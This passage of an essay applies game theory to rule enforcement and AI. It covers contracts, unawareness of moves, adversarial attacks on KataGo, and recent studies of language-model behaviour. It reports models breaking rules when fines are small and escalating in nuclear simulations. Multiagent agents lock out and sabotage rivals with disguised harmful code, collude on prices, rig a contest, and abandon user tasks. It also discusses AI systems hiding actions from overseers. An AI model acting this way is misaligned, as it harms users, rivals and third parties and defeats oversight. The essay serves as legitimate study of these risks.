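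If both players publish such a demand at the same time, neither program meets the other's condition, and both players get 1. Other conflicts can end much worse. Suppose two states claim the same fishing ground, and each sends a captain with armed boats who can share the catch or insist on most of it. If both share, each state gets 5. If only one insists, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they fight, and each gets −20.

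A state that visibly commits to insisting before the other has decided gets 8, because the other's best response is to share. Each state therefore wants to commit first. Thinking it over takes time and may reveal that the other has already committed, which is a good reason to share. A state can thus gain by committing before it has thought, or by refusing to find out what the other has done. If both do this, they fight. Researchers call this problem a commitment race.

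Reading the opponent's program doesn't remove the problem. If a program reads the other one and plays a best response, anyone who knows this can submit a program that always insists and collect 8. A player could instead submit a program that shares with programs that share and fights programs that insist. This deters opponents who read it before choosing their own programs, but it leads to a fight with an opponent who has already committed to insisting. Both players therefore have a reason to publish their deterrent first.

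### Making a failed bargain less costly

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties' representatives would have bargained, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a conflict.

Suppose the captains in the fishing dispute could also leave their weapons at home. If both did, the payoffs would be the same as before, except that a clash would be a scuffle that gives each state 0 instead of −20. If only one captain is armed, the armed captain gets 10 and the unarmed one gets 0. Going armed and sharing is therefore better than going unarmed, whatever the other captain does, so captains left to themselves will bring weapons.

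The states can instead instruct both captains to go unarmed if the other captain has the same instruction, and to decide whether to insist or share as if a clash would still bring −20. The captains then face the same choice as before and should make it in the same way. If they would have shared, or one would have given in, the outcome is unchanged. If they would have fought, each state now gets 0 instead of −20.

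The argument needs three conditions. The captains must treat two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves. They must never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and having such moves available must not affect their other choices. Each state must be able to verify the other's instruction, since a captain who secretly brought weapons would get a payoff of 10. Programs that can read each other could meet this last condition more easily than human captains could.

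The first condition matters because the captains must keep fearing a clash even though it has become much less harmful. Suppose they would originally have played the equilibrium in which each insists 12% of the time, which gives each state 4.64 on average. If they behave the same way under the new instruction, the average rises to about 4.93. But if they respond to the real payoffs, each insists 60% of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, and the average falls to 3.2, lower than if the states had left the weapons on board.

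The proposal also leaves states racing to commit, since a state that commits first to insisting still gets 8. A state that knows a clash will be mild might even choose a more aggressive captain than it otherwise would. The comparison with the original game would then no longer hold, because that game would have had a different captain.

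## Players who have moves the rule-writer does not know about

In the fishing dispute, each state can verify that the other's captain has orders to leave the weapons at home, but a captain can still ram the other boat. If neither state thought of ramming, the orders don't cover it, and the agreement is no longer safe.

All the methods described so far start from a list of moves. Theorists of unawareness see reliance on this list as the most serious gap in these methods. A rule-writer who is unsure of a payoff can allow for a range of values, but no range of values covers a move that nobody has thought of.

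### A violation that looks like compliance

Suppose the regulated party in the inspection game discovers a way to break the rule that a check can't detect. Disguising the violation reduces its value to that party from 10 to 5, but the party gets the 5 whether or not the inspector checks. The inspector suffers the full harm of 20, plus 2 for any check.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
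|---|---|---|
| Regulated party complies | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Regulated party violates openly | −40, −2 | 10, −20 |
| Regulated party disguises a violation | 5, −22 | 5, −20 |

The party always gets 5 from disguise and 0 from compliance, so no checking rate makes it comply. A higher penalty doesn't help, because the inspector never finds anything to punish. An inspector who announces a rate of 0.2 based on the old table expects to lose 0.4 but loses 20.4, compared with 20 for never checking.

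Even an inspector who knew about the disguise would do badly. Open violation is worth 10 − 50*q* to the party, which exceeds the 5 it gets from disguised violation when *q* is below 0.1. The inspector therefore does best by announcing a rate just under 0.1, so that the party violates openly and is sometimes caught. The inspector's loss is then about 18.2. Without commitment, the inspector checks 10% of the time in equilibrium and loses 20, while the party violates openly 10% of the time and disguises its violations 90% of the time. One check in ten finds a violation, as in the original equilibrium, so an analyst who saw only the results of checks could not tell the two games apart.

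Learning from experience doesn't help much either. At the announced rate of 0.2, every check comes back clean, so an inspector who predicts clean checks is always right. The inspector assigns no probability to what the party is really doing, but no check ever contradicts its beliefs.

### Unaware is not the same as unlikely

Giving some small probability to tricks it can't rule out helps a careful inspector only with tricks it has in mind. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, explains that a person who is uncertain about an event can conceive of it but doesn't know whether it happens, while a person who is unaware of the event has no conception of it.

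Suppose a laboratory test that exposes any disguise costs 1 per period. An inspector who thinks there is a 10% chance that the party has a disguise expects to lose 2 per period without the test, and so buys it. At 1%, the expected loss is only 0.2, so the inspector does without the test but can still react to evidence. If harm follows 1% of clean checks by accident, and every clean check when the party is using a disguise, a single case of harm after a clean check raises the inspector's probability of a disguise from 1% to about 50%. An inspector who is unaware that a disguise is possible would put the harm down to accident.

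Assigning an event zero probability is different from being unaware of it, because someone who is certain that there is no disguise must already have the idea of a disguise. Holliday's model reflects this by treating a person as aware of an event if and only if the person is aware of its opposite.

Under an older definition, people are unaware of something if they don't know it and don't know that they don't know it. Holliday objects that this misclassifies overconfident people. His example is an investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable. By the older definition, he is unaware of the firm's profitability, though he thinks about it constantly. He may instead be unaware of the sophisticated fraud the firm is committing. An inspector who takes a run of clean checks as proof of compliance makes the same kind of mistake as the investor.

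Harsanyi's method of listing types of opponent doesn't solve this problem because it assumes every player is aware of all possible moves, as Halpern and Rêgo (2007) note in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. They mention companies that count on customers not realising they can complain, and armies with technology the enemy hasn't imagined.

### A separate game for each point of view

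Halpern and Rêgo explain their approach with a small game. Ann moves first. She can go down, which ends the game with a payoff of 1 for each player, or across, which gives Bob the next move. If Bob goes down, Ann gets 2 and he gets 3. If he goes across, Ann gets 0 and he gets 2.

If Ann knows all this, she goes across, because Bob will prefer to go down. If she is unaware that Bob can go down, she expects to get 0 from going across, so she goes down and each gets 1. Bob ends up with 2 less than if she had known, and Ann with 1 less. Halpern and Rêgo argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong test here, because it depends on whether Ann would keep her strategy if she knew Bob's, and she can't contemplate a strategy that uses a move she is unaware of.

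One approach replaces the single game with a collection of games. One of these is the modeller's game, which is what an all-knowing observer would write down, including how each player's awareness changes during play. The others are subjective games, each of which is what one player takes to be the true game at some point. For every point in every game where a player moves, the collection specifies which game that player believes is being played.

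Now suppose Ann and Bob both know every move, but Ann thinks there is a probability *p* that Bob is unaware of his move down. The collection contains three games:

- In the modeller's game, both players know all the moves.
- In Ann's game, chance first decides whether Bob is aware of his move down.
- In the game an unaware Bob would have in mind, he can only go across, and he thinks Ann sees the game the same way.

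A generalised Nash equilibrium gives each player a strategy for every game that player might believe is the true one, and each strategy must be a best response within its game. Bob goes across if he is unaware and down if he is aware. If Ann thinks he is unaware with probability *p*, she expects 2(1 − *p*) from going across and 1 from going down. She therefore goes across if *p* is below one half. If *p* is above one half, she goes down and each gets 1, even though both know about the better outcome.

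For every value of *p*, there is another equilibrium in which Ann goes down because she expects even an aware Bob to go across. Bob never gets to move, so he has nothing to gain by changing his plan. A companion paper, *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), adapts sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that excludes Bob's plan because it requires a best response even at points that play never reaches.

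Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalised equilibrium. They combine all the games into one large standard game, in which chance picks the game and each point of view a player might have counts as a separate player. The Nash equilibria of the large game correspond exactly to the generalised equilibria. Splitting a player makes sense because Ann can't prepare for discoveries she doesn't expect to make, and she can't change her earlier moves once she learns of a new one.

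The same point weakens threats that a player makes by submitting a program. Rêgo and Halpern observe that a player who may discover new moves cannot write a program for the whole game at the start. If the player can rewrite the program later, the threat is no longer credible.

The existence proof reduces unawareness to an ordinary game, but this large game includes the modeller's game, which only someone who knows every move can write down. In the inspection example, the inspector's subjective game gives the regulated party two moves, while the modeller's game gives it three. The theory correctly predicts that the inspector will check 20% of the time and lose 20.4, but it doesn't help the inspector, who doesn't know about the third move.

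The predictions also depend heavily on which subjective games the analyst attributes to the players. Rêgo and Halpern show that a strategy is rationalizable in a standard game exactly when it is part of a generalised equilibrium of some suitable game with awareness. Every move in the original inspection game is rationalizable, so an analyst free to choose the players' subjective games could explain any move.

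### Hypergames and other models of unawareness

Peter Bennett had proposed a similar idea in 1977 under the name hypergame. Each player in a hypergame has a perceived game, which is their view of who is playing, what each player can do and what each prefers. According to *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025), analysts usually rank the outcomes instead of giving them numerical payoffs. They can then show why a player finds an opponent's choice irrational when it is sensible in the game the opponent perceives.

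The survey illustrates this with a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Ann believes that Bob cannot play paper. In the game she perceives, her best strategy is to play rock two thirds of the time and paper one third, which should win her at least 1/3 per round on average. But Bob can play paper, and does so every time. He beats her rock and draws with her paper, so she loses 2/3 per round on average. Bennett called this kind of result a strategic surprise, and he and Malcolm Dando used hypergames to analyse the fall of France in 1940.

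Ann would soon notice that Bob was playing paper, but other misperceptions can last indefinitely. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that if each player does what the others expect, nobody has a reason to revise a mistaken view of the game. The inspector has no such reason because its checks come back clean.

In work from 2004 and 2005, Yossi Feinberg described each player by the moves and players that the player is aware of, what the player is aware that others are aware of, and so on. In Feinberg's model, opponents a player is unaware of take a default action. Halpern and Rêgo doubt that there is a sensible general rule for choosing that default.

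The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper instead use several descriptions of the world, some more detailed than others. In the inspection game, a coarse description would distinguish only between parties that pass a check and parties that fail it. A finer one would divide those that pass into compliers and disguisers. The inspector reasons with the coarse description, so he cannot conceive of the finer distinction. Holliday reports that this model is the most widely used in applied work.

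The models also differ in how they handle probability and equilibrium, but an analyst must know the missing move to apply any of them to the inspector's problem. They are therefore most useful for explaining a failure afterwards or advising the player who knows the move. For example, an insurer that knows more about possible accidents than its customers do can use such a model to decide which accidents to mention in the contract.

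### Knowing only that something is missing

Sometimes a player suspects that the list of moves is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual move" to the player's subjective game. The player can't describe this move and can only guess what would follow from it. The guess may be wrong, and the move may not exist. They compare this to a chess program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is.

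A guess at the probability that a party has an unknown move can still affect a decision. Suppose the inspector can forbid the regulated activity, which is worth 5 per period to the public. If the party complies at a checking rate of 0.2, allowing the activity yields 5 − 0.4 = 4.6. If the inspector suspects, with probability *r*, that the party has some move that would cause a loss of 20, the expected value is 4.6 − 20*r*, so the inspector should allow the activity only if *r* is below 0.23. Halpern and Rêgo similarly suggest that a state may be more willing to make peace if it suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon, and that a player who expects to learn of new options may put off a decision.

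Both numbers are guesses about something the inspector can't describe, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The inspector also can't fix the problem by rewarding compliance, because a disguised violation looks like compliance and would earn the same reward. The reward would have to depend on something that the unknown move can't imitate.

### Paying a share of the results

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a similar problem in employment. A principal hires an agent but knows only some of the actions the agent could take. Each action has a cost to the agent and produces some output, which may be partly random. The principal sees only the output, so pay can depend only on that. Pay can never be negative. She judges a contract by her lowest expected profit over every possible set of actions that includes the ones she knows.

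Suppose she knows of one action that costs the agent *c* and produces *E* on average, and she offers him a share *a* of the output.

1. The known action would give the agent *aE* − *c*.
2. He will choose a different action only if it gives him at least as much. No action has a negative cost, so his expected pay is at least *aE* − *c* whatever he does.
3. For every unit the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − *a*)/*a*. Her expected profit is therefore at least

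(1 − *a*)/*a* × (*aE* − *c*) = (1 − *a*)(*E* − *c*/*a*).

This guarantee is highest when *a* is the square root of *c*/*E*. With *E* = 100 and *c* = 25, the best share is 0.5, which guarantees the principal 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 25. A share of 0.4 guarantees 22.5, and a share of 0.6 about 23.3. With the best share, the principal gets 50 if the agent takes the known action. In the worst case, the agent prefers an unknown action that costs nothing and produces slightly more than 50, so the principal gets just over 25.

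A bonus for hitting a target can do much worse for the principal than giving the agent a share of output. Suppose the known action always produces 100 and costs the agent 25, and the principal is sure that he has no other productive action. She could offer a bonus of 26 for an output of 100 and keep 74, leaving him a gain of 1. But suppose he can also take a free gamble that produces 100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. The gamble earns him 1.3 on average, so he takes it, and the principal's expected profit falls to 3.7. With a half share, the gamble would earn him only 2.5, compared with 25 from the known action, so he would choose the known action.

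In this example, a larger bonus of 50 for producing 100 also guarantees the principal 25, as the share does, because the target is exactly what the known action always produces. If the target were 60, no bonus could guarantee more than about 7.5. Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear contract, which pays a fixed share of output. If every known action other than doing nothing could lead to any possible level of output, only linear contracts achieve the best guarantee.

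The proof starts from any other contract and finds the worst case for the principal. Carroll plots the expected output and expected pay in that case as a point, then draws a straight line through it that lies on or above the contract's pay at every level of output. If the principal pays according to this line, the agent is at least as well off and the principal's guarantee is no lower. The principal can then drop any fixed payment without affecting the agent's choice, so the contract pays the agent only a share of output.

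The result depends on the agent being unable to pay the principal. If he could, she would guarantee herself 75 by charging him that amount in advance and letting him keep all the output. She can't improve her guarantee by offering a menu of contracts, though Carroll suggests that choosing a contract at random might help. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) shows that, under one way of modelling how the principal learns about the unknown actions over time, she can do no better than repeat Carroll's contract every period.

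*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a related result, in which linear contracts also give the best guarantee to a principal who knows the cost and average output of every action but not how the output varies. However, a linear contract can fall short of the optimal one by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of actions, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026).

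### When the agent can fake the results

The same idea works in the inspection game if someone can measure the harm and trace it to the party that caused it. A violation causes harm of 20, and a party that had to pay slightly more than half of that would lose by violating, openly or in disguise, even if the inspector never came. The rule-writer wouldn't need to know how the disguise worked.

But the party may also be able to hide the harm. Carroll assumes that the principal sees the true output, and he warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could steal all of it. Faking output is just as damaging, since an agent on a half share who produces nothing but makes it look like 100 collects 50 at the principal's expense. Linear contracts protect the principal from unknown ways of producing output, but not from unknown ways of interfering with its measurement.

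A stronger measuring instrument helps only as long as it is more capable than the party it measures. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, reaches a similar conclusion about a score for chess players that depends partly on a computer's evaluation of their moves. Players who judge positions better than the computer may be able to raise their scores by playing moves they know to be inferior.

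Even an accurate measurement may leave out much of what the principal wants. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better to weaken the reward for a task that is easy to measure, so that the agent doesn't neglect other tasks. They gave the example of paying teachers a fixed salary instead of by test scores. This problem doesn't arise in Carroll's basic model, because the output is everything the principal cares about.

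### Filling the gaps in contracts and AI objectives

A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on decades of work by economists and lawyers to explain why people usually can't write one. They can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts nobody can verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. One party may also notice a gap and keep quiet, because mentioning it would give away valuable information. A regulated party that has found a way to disguise its conduct has the same reason to keep quiet.

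Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers have the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which scores what the system does in each situation, and the system learns to obtain high rewards. The function may be right for the situations the designer considered and wrong for others. For example, a system rewarded for points in a boat race circled the targets without finishing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, so they think designers should plan for an incomplete reward function, just as economists study the best incomplete contract.

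The economics of incomplete contracts suggests some ways to handle moves the rule-writer didn't foresee. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what happens, and it can be best to give that right to the party whose unspecified decisions matter most. In the simplest case, the principal sells the business to the agent, who then cares about all its results. The equivalent for an AI system is a reward based on wider consequences. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for the network's advertising revenue and penalized for bad publicity. This covers more unforeseen cases than a narrow reward, but the wider measures can also have gaps.

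Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield place more weight on the institutions that surround human contracts. They compare a robot and a person who are each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. The person's contract doesn't cover vases either, but the person walks around it because courts and social norms add an implied term to the contract. The person expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed for breaking it.

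A law can cover moves that nobody listed by forbidding any act that defeats the purpose of the inspection rule. Suppose a party that disguises a violation gets 5 if the disguise goes undiscovered and −40 if it is discovered. If the probability of discovery is *d*, a disguised violation is worth 5 − 45*d* on average, which is negative once *d* exceeds 1/9. The rule-writer doesn't have to foresee the disguise, but someone has to uncover it in more than one case in nine.

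Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI systems will also need outside norms. The system would have to learn to predict what a community would condemn, rather than follow a fixed set of programmed values, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, it may be acceptable for a robot carrying boxes to break a vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. Designers would also have to make the system treat predicted condemnation as a penalty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that fines and lost business seem hard to apply to a machine, so this built-in penalty would have to play the role that shame and guilt play in people. They leave open whether AI systems will also need specialised legal institutions to settle doubtful cases.

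Their proposal dates from 2018, before language models trained on vast amounts of human writing came into wide use. Such a model can usually predict that people would object to a broken vase, but getting it to count that objection against an action is a separate problem. A system that predicts disapproval accurately but gives it no weight can also identify which actions to hide.

For more strategic systems, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest watching whether a system is willing to ask for human guidance. A system loses more by being overruled when its goals differ from those of its designers, so its willingness to ask might be evidence that the goals match. They point out that counting the requests would not be enough, because a system could ask only about decisions on which it expected agreement and make the others on its own.

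## Evidence on whether capable players play equilibrium strategies

A rule-writer who has listed every move still has to predict which ones the other side will choose. Orthodox theorists expect capable, experienced players to end up close to an equilibrium. Those who model the opponent directly expect each player to have different habits and mistakes, which a good forecaster can use.

Games that reward unpredictability offer a way to test whether capable players play equilibrium strategies. In equilibrium, every move a player uses does equally well on average, and the player's past moves don't help predict the next one.

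A player can fall short of equilibrium for several reasons. Some players can't work out the equilibrium, and may get closer with practice or more computing power. Others can work it out from the payoffs in the analyst's table but care about something else, or care about different things depending on how someone describes the situation. Greater skill won't make these players easier to predict. Still others beat almost everyone they meet but lose to an opponent trained specifically against them.

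### Cards, serves and penalty kicks

In 1987, Barry O'Neill published an experiment in which two players each chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. One player won if both chose the joker or if they chose different number cards, and the other won otherwise. In equilibrium, each plays the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of the rounds.

Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, and their average choices and winning rates were close to the equilibrium. But James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected the hypothesis that the players were following equilibrium strategies. Players differed widely from one another, which the averages did not show, and many players' choices depended on earlier rounds.

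Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) looked instead at people who had practised one game for most of their lives. They recorded about 3,000 serves from ten matches between leading tennis players. A server usually aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. Walker and Wooders divided the serves into 40 groups by match, server and side of the court, and compared how often the server won the point after serving in each direction. The difference was statistically significant in only one group, although chance alone would produce about two. But the servers changed direction too often for their choices to be random.

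Each set of data had about 75 serves, so the test would usually miss a difference of ten percentage points in winning rates. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Winning rates were very close to the theory's predictions for men and somewhat less close for women, and higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium than lower-ranked ones.

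Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. Kickers find it easier to shoot to one side, called their natural side. The table shows how often they scored.

| | Goalkeeper dives to natural side | Goalkeeper dives to other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

If the goalkeeper dives to the other side with probability *q*, the two kicks are equally good when

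69.9(1 − *q*) + 92.9*q* = 95.0(1 − *q*) + 58.3*q*,

which gives *q* = 0.42. The same calculation for the goalkeeper shows that kickers should shoot to the other side 38.5% of the time. The real figures were 42.3% for goalkeepers and 40.0% for kickers. Palacios-Huerta also tested 42 players individually. For nearly all of them, both sides were about equally successful, and their earlier choices didn't help to predict the next one.

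It is less clear whether this skill carries over to unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professional soccer players also played close to equilibrium in laboratory card games. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found no such transfer in 2010 when they tested American soccer players and professional poker and bridge players. A firm that is inspected every few years has had far less practice than any of these professionals.

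### Poker and Go programs

Programs can practise much more than people. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand against it. In 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals by an average of about 0.15 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands of two-player poker without fixed bet sizes. Its designers aimed to approximate the equilibrium, not to find the professionals' weaknesses.

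Beating strong opponents doesn't prove that a program is close to equilibrium. In 2017, Lisý and Bowling tested several programs that played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Using a simple search for good replies, they won more than three big blinds per hand from the programs, while a player who folded every hand would have lost only 0.75.

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat leading programs without a computer's help.

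In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, which included training KataGo repeatedly against new adversaries and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three defended programs, winning between 78% and 91% of their games, mostly with variations on it.

KataGo's payoffs were fixed and it had plenty of computing power, so its defeats show only that it was exploitable. The adversary could also train indefinitely against an unchanging copy of KataGo, an advantage that a regulated party often lacks.

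### The same dilemma with and without a story

A poker or Go program has the single fixed aim of winning. Language models learn from human writing and take many of their aims from instructions, so an analyst can't assume that the payoff table matches their aims.

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for advice on 1,535 dangerous situations based on a published catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Each situation was a version of one of six simple games with two players and two moves.

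In 61% of cases, the models recommended the action that was best for the two sides combined. That rate doesn't measure equilibrium play, since the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and showed the models only the payoffs. On average, the models chose the equilibrium move 91% of the time, so most of the cooperation in the stories can't have come from an inability to find the equilibrium. When the researchers kept the stories but added the payoffs, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and one other game rose by 7.7 percentage points.

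A defender of standard theory could reasonably argue that the models' choices reflect the harm described in the stories, which the payoff table leaves out. But the analyst would then need a different table for each way of describing the same problem. The result also provides little evidence about games in which players have to randomise, because the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma is easy to find.

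The other game was Chicken, in which each side can swerve or go straight and the worst outcome is a crash, where both go straight. Six models also played versions that added a binding agreement or an exchange of messages. When they were told that the other side would swerve, they often went straight, which is a best response to that belief. But the other side had received the same kind of assurance, and crashes rose from 6% to 38% with agreements and to 26% with messages. These models could respond to a prediction, but they didn't allow for their opponent doing the same.

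The benchmark covers only single encounters in which both sides have the same choices and know the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues point out that this excludes inspection games. The models also gave advice instead of acting, and in the main results each played against itself.

### When a fine lowers compliance

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, put models in a position closer to that of a regulated party. They told twelve models to buy toner cartridges for a company and to watch costs. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier without the relevant certificate charged $2,800, and the cheapest with one charged $5,200.

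Some versions also included the information that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Breaking the rule saved the same amount, so even a certain fine would only have cancelled the saving. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier when the regulation "requires" it and when the text only mentions that a regulation exists.

| | "Requires", no fine stated | "Requires", small fine | Rule mentioned, no fine stated | Rule mentioned, small fine |
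|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study in which parents collected their children late from daycare more often after the centres introduced a fine. They conclude that a stated penalty turns a prohibition into a price. When the fine was large and an audit likely, Gemini 3 Flash went back to complying every time under the stricter wording.

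When the rule used the word "requires", a small fine made no difference to compliance in five of the twelve models, although the paper's introduction claims that penalty information reduced compliance in all of them. Each figure also rests on at most 25 attempts, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. Chance could explain the fall from 100% to 93%, but not the fall from 100% to 34%.

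The large falls in compliance may have another explanation. A buyer who reads only that the law requires something might expect a heavy penalty, and learning that the fine is small and an audit unlikely would lower that expectation. The buyer could then comply less even if its payoffs stayed the same. The experiment doesn't separate this from a change in what the model values. It also doesn't test equilibrium play, because the instructions stated a fixed audit risk and no inspector reacted to what the models did.

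A deadline affected compliance even more than a fine did. None of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time when the rule was only mentioned, the fine was small, and an employee said the purchase was urgent. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Deadlines also mattered in simulated crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

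At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Payne examined 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. The opponent backed down after only 25% of them, and after 18% of those that went as far as tactical use. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

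The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and the larger the gap between the two sides' actions, the more it gained. A side that stepped down after a nuclear threat would usually lose territory, so the models' refusal to back down may have been a competent response to the rules. The 25% is not an estimate of how often nuclear threats would work between real states. Payne did not calculate an equilibrium, so we can't tell from these games how close the models came to playing one.

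GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Payne suggests that its training had given it a preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat overrode. He acknowledges that he can't prove this, and that the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Standard theory explains at least part of the change more simply, because a deadline is part of the game and a player who is about to lose for good has less reason to wait.

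The change hurt opponents who relied on GPT-5.2's past behavior. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger action than it took. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into full nuclear war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the middle range they were more extreme than announced 70% of the time. The other models had access to this record and could have exploited the pattern, but they did not adapt to it. So the players were predictable in some respects, but their opponents predicted them poorly.

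### Agents with incompatible orders

The conflict was part of the instructions in Payne's games, but the agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) ran into one without warning. Three copies of one Claude model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for up to four hours and ran 120 trials per model.

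The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work, and planted harmful code disguised as a rival's. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or didn't end. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

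In several trials, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to decide which language performed best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and gave up the task their user had set them. An analyst who treated each agent's instructions as its payoffs would have expected the losers to carry on. Anthropic sees such judgement as useful when instructions are unclear, but it also made the instructions a poor guide to the agents' behaviour.

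Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each told to maximise its own profit. If they had met only once, competition would have driven the price down to about their cost. Agents given a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. This is consistent with equilibrium play, because collusion can be an equilibrium among sellers who expect to keep meeting.

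Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branches the same name. This could be a serious weakness in a conflict that rewards unpredictability, since an opponent with access to the model could run it to see what it would likely do. Anthropic did not test this possibility directly.

It did test how easily a liar could mislead an agent. The agent made a series of decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted sources. One source sometimes lied, and nobody had warned the agent. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An opponent that learned which lies worked, as the Go adversary learned which positions KataGo misplayed, might do considerably more damage than a liar following a fixed script.

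### Differences between models

The results are specific to the models tested and don't rank them consistently. Grok 4.1 Fast almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma stories, yet it always obeyed the purchasing rule when the wording was strict, with or without a small fine. Gemini 3 Flash also cooperated rarely, in 18% of those stories, but a small fine made it break the rule in most cases. It was also the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war in Payne's games.

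Newer models may behave quite differently from older ones, and the changes don't always go in the same direction. Anthropic's agents running Mythos 5 were much better at ending their conflicts than those running Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 79% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, while the later GPT-5.1 cooperated in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 59%. Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and how well both sides did.

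A rule-writer who wants to predict an AI agent from its past behaviour would therefore have to repeat the tests for each new model, in conditions close to those it will work in. There may be little time to do this. The developers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew both models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests.

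## Evidence on whether all the moves can be listed in advance

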